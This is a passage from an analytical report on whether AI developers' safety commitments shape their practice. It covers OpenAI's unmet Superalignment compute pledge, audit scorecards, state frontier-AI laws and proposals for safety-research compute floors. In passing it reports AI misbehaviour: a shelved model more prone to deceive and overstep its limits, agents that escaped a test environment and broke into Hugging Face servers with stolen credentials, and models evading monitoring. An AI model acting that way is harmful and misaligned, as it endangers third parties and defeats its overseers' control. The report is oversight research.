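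Slow implementation may therefore explain some of the gap that Ali and colleagues found. But a few of the reviewed studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where companies already faced privacy or discrimination law. These companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it. The evidence for progress also consists mostly of people's accounts of their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, three used contextual inquiry to observe people at work, and two ran controlled experiments.

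For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product management, the role that the ethics staff had regarded as holding the power. The managers said they mostly upheld standards that senior leaders had set. Some assumed that another team had already checked whether a product was responsible, the same diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed for their AI agents.

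About 14% of the survey respondents had tried adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The odds of doing so were 14 times as high among those whose company had a policy on generative AI. The ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, for example, about 42% of people with one would. The policy may not cause the testing, since a company that cares about safety is likely to have a policy and to test. Clear incentives were associated with audits and adversarial testing but not reliably with privacy precautions, which one person can take without slowing a launch. Many respondents worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail, so the survey is weak evidence about frontier developers.

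### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

On July 5, 2023, a month after Ali and colleagues published their study, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it. The company promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years, which was the nearest thing to a self-imposed minimum for safety research. Leike wrote at the time that the 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

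The pledge covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later did not count. If its total compute grew fivefold, the promised share would shrink from 20% to 4%. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the team, and said that many teams would contribute. It gave no yearly schedule and no rule for deciding which work counted.

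Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received anything close to 20%. One said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the fourth year.

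In April 2026, the New Yorker reported more precisely that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The magazine drew on memos by Sutskever and on notes that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took while at OpenAI. Amodei had left well before the pledge, so the number cannot come from his notes.

The size of the shortfall depends on the schedule. The table uses the measure applied earlier to share buybacks, on the assumption that the 1% to 2% is a yearly share of the same compute the pledge referred to.

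| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Share of that amount not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% | 90% to 95% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 60% to 80% |
| Most of it in the fourth year | 1% to 2% | Little or none |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still been on schedule, provided it delivered at least 14% in the fourth. If the percentage is measured in GPU-hours, supplying old hardware makes the team's real share of computing power smaller than that percentage, because an older chip does less work in an hour.

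OpenAI could also argue that other teams' alignment work counted towards the 20%, since the announcement had said those teams would contribute. Kahn's sources described what the Superalignment team received, so their accounts do not establish how much compute the rest of the company used on alignment. There is strong evidence that the team got far less than readers of the announcement would have expected, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the literal terms, because they were so loose.

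### Refused requests and a lost sponsor

According to Kahn's sources, the team's compute came out of the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team therefore had to keep competing with OpenAI's other projects for compute that the company had promised over four years. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati replied to Kahn. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

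In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the team's access to compute got worse after he left, while the sixth said the team had had the same trouble from the start.

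These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since something can get worse only if it was already imperfect. They differ over how much Sutskever had been protecting the team, but in either version the public promise itself had little force. If he had protected the team well, the pledge depended on one person's standing with the chief executive. If he had not, even a cofounder could not get the promised compute out of the quarterly budget.

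OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work. In public posts under his own name, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute over the previous few months, a milder claim than the anonymous sources made.

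OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They also argued for more effort on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future models safe. In Kahn's account, they defended a change of method and did not dispute the complaint about compute. An OpenAI representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

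Some of the work continued after the team ended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. He also estimated that the number of staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year, with people "individually giving up". He made this estimate after leaving the company, though he still had friends who worked there. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record.

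None of these accounts mentions a model that OpenAI trained differently or released later because of something the Superalignment team found. That alone would be weak evidence of decoupling, because the team was studying systems that did not exist yet, and even a well-supported team might have found nothing that applied to the next release. The refused requests are better evidence because they show that the pledge did not govern how managers divided compute.

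### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, safety tests did change a decision at OpenAI. The company confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to poor results on alignment tests. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its limits to complete a task. OpenAI had also recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

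This is the clearest sign of integration in the public record of OpenAI's safety work, because a company that kept its tests only for show would have released the model. OpenAI's leaders took the advice about Astra, but it is less clear that the safety staff could have stopped the release if the leaders had wanted to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's own rules, under which the chief executive or someone he designates makes "all final decisions" after hearing an internal safety group's recommendations. Those rules would have let the leaders reject the advice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, similar to the launch "keys" once suggested for the shuttle: a company should be able to name who can stop a deployment, not just advise against it.

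They also had commercial reasons to take it. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, so another incident would have been costly. The harder test would be a model that customers loved but the safety staff considered dangerous. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but objected to a private company making it.

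The shelving also bears on the 2024 argument, because it resulted from the kind of testing that Altman and Brockman had said they wanted more of. That testing affected a product more visibly than any reported work by the Superalignment team. Success with Astra does not show that the team's research had become unnecessary, though one could conclude that OpenAI replaced research that did not affect its decisions with testing that did. Tests catch only what people already know how to test for, and OpenAI had set up the team because it expected people to become unable to supervise much smarter systems reliably.

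### Three dismissals and two explanations

Less than two weeks after the Astra announcement, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say what information was involved.

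Korbak wrote that the reason his managers gave for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

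An outsider cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Staff authorized to talk to an evaluator can still reveal something they should not, and a company could use a confidentiality rule to punish candour. The firings did not stop METR's investigation, because METR had already published a detailed report in late August. Neither side described a training run or release that the dispute affected.

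The effect on the remaining staff could matter more, and it does not depend on who is right. The three said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI staff may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, or say less. This is the personal risk that Ali and colleagues' interviewees described, and here the company had invited the outsiders in.

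### Research that became part of monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team studies the mechanisms inside AI models that produce their answers, and for years its main aim was to explain them completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

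One reason for the shift is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only written reasoning could miss more. The team also helps investigate incidents in which models misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

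If the monitors work as Lindsey describes, they are a sign of integration. A stronger sign would be an alert that led someone to retrain a model or delay its release. The account comes from inside the team, which has an interest in showing that its work is useful.

The company's immediate problems also changed what the team studied. That may have been worthwhile, particularly if a full explanation of a neural network was a long way off. But a team that chooses projects by how soon they will help could neglect dangers that are several years away, which the Superalignment team was created to address. Under a safety research floor, a developer could count both production monitoring and research on those later dangers, and monitoring would be much easier to justify to its engineers.

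### Which decisions become public

Kahn's sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. While the provision was in place, outsiders could not easily tell from other former employees' silence whether they were satisfied. Those who did talk may have been unusually angry. The six sources' accounts are also not independent, since people who worked with the same small team would have heard many of the same things from each other.

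A company's statements have the opposite bias. OpenAI's account of the Astra tests is fairly credible because it reveals something unflattering about OpenAI's model. But a company can choose which decisions to announce, and is unlikely to announce that it released a model over its safety staff's objections.

Conflict also gets more attention than cooperation. Journalists write about a resignation or a firing, but not about an engineer rerunning an experiment because a safety researcher asked. This makes it risky to compare companies by the number of bad stories about them. The public knows much more about quarrels at OpenAI than about ordinary decisions there or at any other company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026), an informed judgment but one made from outside the company.

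People with long-term access to a company could see what former employees and press officers leave out. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors. If such evaluators logged each warning from a safety team and how managers responded, they would also record the warnings that managers quietly accepted.

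## Outside checks of AI companies' published safety commitments

Most outsiders never see an AI company's internal warnings, so they judge the company by what it publishes. They list its promises, look for public evidence that it kept each one, and decide how to treat promises for which they find none. That decision matters a great deal because companies publish little about many of their promises. Counting missing evidence as failure penalizes companies that kept a promise without publicizing it, while leaving those promises out of the assessment rewards companies for not publishing evidence.

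### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, research risks to society, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes/no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. It accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and a company with no such evidence scored zero on that question.

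Two of the researchers independently scored every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%). About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was only about midway between chance and perfect agreement. They attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, and the whole team settled the disputed answers by discussion.

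The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that signing changed anything.

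Two of the questions directly concern safety functions. Twelve of the 16 companies got credit for advancing AI safety research, but only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. A company earned that point only if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI and Anthropic did not earn it. Their teams may still have had power, because research papers are public, while a team's authority may appear only in internal rules and meetings.

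### Missing evidence and easy points

Under this scoring rule, the result for each question combines two things:

share of companies with a point = share that keep the promise × share of those that publish proof.

A low score can mean that many companies broke a promise, or that many kept it but didn't publish proof. If 80% of companies keep a promise and half of those publish proof, 40% receive credit. The share is the same if only 40% keep the promise and all of them publish proof.

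The security of model weights best shows why a score of zero is not evidence of policy–practice decoupling. The average security score was 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its table, apparently because Palantir gets no points in the abstract and full marks in the table. Either figure is low, but companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they protect their models. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the security questions, so others could probably say more. The companies had also never promised to publish evidence, apart from a commitment on public reporting.

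Other points were too easy to get. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images as such, but many got full marks because they had no models that generate either. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit a constructive step even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. This made the scoring more consistent, but it also let a company score well for a program that did little to change its core business.

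### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgment instead of yes/no questions. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. They used 37 indicators, which they could weight as they saw fit. Each company's overall grade is the average across the six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

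The table also includes the White House scores for the companies that took part in both exercises.

| Company | White House score, 2024 | Index grade, 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | – | D- (0.88) | D | F |
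| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | – | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | D- | F |

Existential safety here means how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future AI systems, including the loss of human control. Every company did worse on it than on sharing information. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored above the others because of their research and support for outside researchers.

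The Index can use evidence that Wang and colleagues excluded, such as investigative journalism, but it still depends mainly on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. It also says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. The Index does not grade spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

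Some indicators directly measure disclosure or agreement with a position. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. A company could do both without changing how it tests a model. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. For some of the lowest-ranked companies, a few reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. There might also be no reports if employees are afraid to speak.

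Being candid can even count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing related to its internal use of new models, and it said the testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers reasonably treated this as a weakness, but they could not tell whether the other companies tested any earlier. A company that cared only about its grade might therefore have left the question blank.

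These scores are still useful for identifying which companies have published a safety framework, a document describing how the company will assess and control severe risks. Five of the nine had one. The scores are much weaker evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks when a release is at stake.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. The Index's reviewers came to a similar conclusion and included Meta. They were mainly concerned with promises to pause development if a model came close to a danger threshold:

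- Anthropic had committed itself to pausing even if no one else did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead has it consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.
- OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind, in the reviewers' judgment, has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

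The documents contain some qualifications. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows weaker safeguards only if the company confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic defended its revision by arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

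That argument has some force, since a pause by one company might only change which company builds the dangerous model first. But competitors already existed when the companies made their original promises, and a promise to pause alone was valuable in large part because it didn't depend on them. The Future of Life Institute warns that letting every company relax its rules because of the others could lead to a race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything lasting in its place.

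These revisions show weak promises rather than policy–practice decoupling. The companies changed their policies openly, and nothing in the reviewers' account shows that they were secretly ignoring the old ones. It would be more suspicious if a company rewrote a rule just before a release that the rule would have blocked. xAI's framework has a different weakness. It sets risk thresholds but has no procedure linking them to deployment decisions, so the company could release a model that crosses a threshold and still comply with its own policy.

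The Index's best evidence that policy and practice are decoupled concerns whistleblowing. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. The mismatch was sharpest at Meta, whose policy scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize it. A few of the other cases are only allegations, and a single dispute does not establish a lasting gap. Insiders' accounts of OpenAI's Superalignment pledge are more informative about lasting gaps, because they describe how managers repeatedly divided the compute.

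### California's law on published frameworks

In California, a large AI developer that breaks its published safety promises may now be breaking the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law is concerned with catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These companies have four main duties:

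- **Framework:** They must publish a safety framework, carry it out and comply with it. It has to explain how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and decide whether to deploy a model.
- **Risk reports:** When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.
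- **Incidents:** They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Whistleblowers:** They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. They must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who used it monthly updates.

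The duty to comply with the framework makes one kind of policy–practice decoupling illegal. If a company commits in its framework to running a certain test before every release and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

But SB 53 does little to prevent weak promises. It requires a company to describe its approach to danger thresholds but sets no standard for how strict they must be. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend vague commitments, since a promise to "consider" something is hard to break. Companies can also keep their legal obligations separate from their other promises. Anthropic, for instance, wrote a compliance framework for SB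 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the attorney general might have trouble enforcing a promise that appears only in the policy.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties. A single fine would cost a company far less than delaying an important model, though it might still fear the publicity or the penalties for repeated violations.

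The incident rules are narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A year with few reports could therefore include many events that a safety researcher would consider serious.

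### Who checks compliance in California

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify whether companies follow their frameworks. The attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. A developer that quietly skipped a promised test would then run little risk of being caught unless someone inside the company spoke up.

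Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state should let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the power to check it. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, because rules written too early could entrench policies that do not work.

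The Carnegie report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report and the critics both want independent checks, so their disagreement is partly about timing. The report treats SB 53 as a first step towards those checks, while Americans for Responsible Innovation was arguing against making the law a national standard. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the incident reports, which gives them useful knowledge and also a stake in the outcome.

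In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". To show policy–practice decoupling, the state would need to identify a safeguard that OpenAI had promised and did not apply. Inadequate safeguards alone would not show this, because a company can follow its framework exactly and still have inadequate safeguards if the framework is too weak.

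### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that it brings the state closer to California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to disclose an incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, large developers must file disclosure statements and help pay for the office, and repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. An office with its own staff and income could question developers before anything goes wrong, which an attorney general who relies on tips is less likely to do.

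In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

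The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, sets out how the audits would work. The auditor must see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, and must report whether the company has substantially complied. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out the framework. Most companies got no credit on this last question in the White House study, and an auditor with access to internal rules and emails would be much better placed to answer it. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

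The bill bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the auditor's fee to the findings. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies did in Gujarat when auditors falsely reported compliance. The bill also doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

Even an honest audit of this kind would not strengthen weak promises, since it mainly checks whether a company complies with the law and its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes to separate the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework meets a minimum federal standard. Private firms could eventually help with the first question, but only the government would decide the second. Developers would pay these firms through a fund run by the regulator,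 much as Gujarat's experiment used a central pool. The group admits that no healthy market of such firms exists yet, so the government would have to do all the examinations itself at first, which would require experts whom AI companies are also trying to hire.

The two questions correspond only roughly to the two forms of decoupling. A failure on the first is policy–practice decoupling. A framework could pass both tests and still fail to prevent a disaster because the federal standard was wrong. That would be means–ends decoupling by the regulator as well as the company.

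### New York City's audits of hiring software

A New York City law shows how difficult it can be to tell from public documents whether companies comply with an audit requirement. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, post the results, and tell applicants that they use the tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

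The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer largely decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with nothing posted may use no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters still make the real decisions, or may be breaking the law. The investigators could not tell which from the employer's website. Wright and colleagues call such cases "null compliance" because a missing posting does not establish a violation.

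The same discretion may have affected which audits became public. In nearly all of the posted audits, every group's selection rate was at least 80% of the highest group's rate, a common threshold for spotting possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it, and then posted nothing.

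The state AI laws leave less room for this excuse. Whether a company has passed 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue is a matter of fact, and only a few companies are near those thresholds. If one of them posts no audit in Illinois once the duty applies, that will be much stronger evidence of a violation than it was when an employer posted none in New York City. Companies will still have discretion over what counts as a critical safety incident or a material change to a framework, so an absence of incident reports will remain hard to interpret.

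## How a safety research floor could be met in form only, and what would prevent it

Under the new state laws on frontier AI, officials and auditors mainly check whether a company has done what its own framework promises. A safety research floor would instead require the company to devote a minimum share of its resources to safety research. The company could meet that requirement by relabelling capabilities research as safety research, or by paying for real safety research that never affects a model. How easily it could do either depends on how the rule defines the share and who checks it. Two proposals from the second half of 2026 are detailed enough to judge.

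### Minimum shares enforced through publication

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project spent about a week on their August proposal and call it tentative. It describes several ways to control when US companies build more capable models, starting with a temporary pause. The next option includes a safety research floor and would require companies to use at least, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could let companies automate their research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

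Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the risk itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. But such a limit would take longer to prepare and, because risk estimates are subjective, would be more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

A 70% minimum for customers and a 25% floor for safety research would leave 5% for everything else, including capabilities research, which gets 64% in Dean and Larsen's example. Most of the slowdown would therefore come from the customer minimum, because with the 25% floor alone, a company could still spend most of the remaining 75% on capabilities.

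Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check both shares. They would not have to decide which projects count as safety research, because each company would publish all the code and outputs from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. If a company used that compute for capabilities research, its rivals would get the results, and outsiders could notice the worst violations. The government would also measure how capable the companies' models are, partly with private tests that are harder to game, and adjust the minimum shares in response.

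The publication rule should discourage a company from relabelling its best capabilities research, but it does little to make the safety research good. A company could publish thousands of competent experiments on questions its own engineers don't care about, and the auditor would have to accept them all.

The 25% figure may have a loose basis. ptd, who wants companies to commit to it in advance, took it from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The commitment would start once a model scored 205 on the ECI index. ptd got that number by assuming that danger doubles every 5 points and comparing the Chernobyl disaster, at $700 billion, with the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The gap is a little over seven doublings, or about 36 points. Adding that to 169, the score of the strongest public model at the time of the attack, gives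 205.

ptd calls the assumption about danger heavily simplified and inaccurate, and values the commitment mainly as a precedent. The cost of safety equipment in a power plant is a poor guide to how much research an unsolved problem needs. A company could not tell from the percentage when it had done enough, so reaching the percentage might become the whole aim.

### Accounting for every job

Dean and Larsen propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the disclosures. The process has three steps before the auditor arrives:

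- **Logging:** The company records every job in a database. For a research job, the entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, the owner, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. When a model answers a question, the entry also shows whether the exchange feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep it.
- **Classification:** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle.
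- **Disclosure:** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the breakdown, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 research projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented shares for a company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

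| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effects on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They propose a cap on capabilities work rather than a floor for safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI itself) by about a year, though they are not very confident in any single detail. A company could meet the cap without doing any safety research by giving all the freed compute to customers.

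A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP) would allow a similar choice. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies would have an incentive to move resources either to wider use of existing AI or to safety-related research.

A cap has one advantage over a floor. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, a job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research, so a company gains nothing by pointing out its safety benefits. Under a floor, the company would want the same job to count as safety research. A legislature could apply a similar rule to a floor by counting a job only if it has minimal effects on capabilities. That would exclude some useful safety research but remove much of the benefit of relabelling.

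Few companies could produce these accounts today. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two published sets of guidelines for counting AI costs and compute, one of them from an industry group. Gan reports that Anthropic told investors it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that the company's 6% figure for safety relied on best-effort labels.

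Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to withstand the pressure a binding limit would create, and propose stronger audits that they think could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would still be larger than the 4% that goes to research with minimal effects on capabilities in their example, and would equal about a quarter of a 25% floor.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to report the figures where a false statement has consequences. A company could first include them in its safety framework under California's SB 53, and later in its financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect the chief executive and board to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for them.

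### An invented company that reports 25%

Suppose the law requires companies to use 25% of their compute for safety research, and a hypothetical company reports exactly that. Of those 25 percentage points, 8 go to capabilities work relabeled as safety research, and 7 go to real safety studies that don't inform any decision. The remaining 10 go to research that affects what the company does.

| Part of the reported 25% | Points | Check that could find it |
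|---|---|---|
| Relabelled capabilities work | 8 | Outside reviewers read the code and results of randomly chosen jobs |
| Real studies that no decision uses | 7 | Someone follows each finding to the people who could act on it |
| Real studies that affect decisions | 10 | Tests show whether those decisions reduced risk |

An auditor who only confirmed that the chips had run would report full compliance. By the measure applied earlier to share buybacks, the gap between what the law requires and what affects decisions is

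1 − (10 ÷ 25) = 0.6.

Relabelled work makes up 32% of the reported total, somewhat more than the 24% estimated for R&D at Chinese companies that responded to the tax break. A random sample of 30 projects, the number Dean and Larsen suggest, would contain about ten relabelled ones on average, so the auditor would almost certainly draw some. Recognizing them is harder, but even if reviewers recognized only one in five, they would find at least one about 86% of the time. They would, however, greatly underestimate the total.

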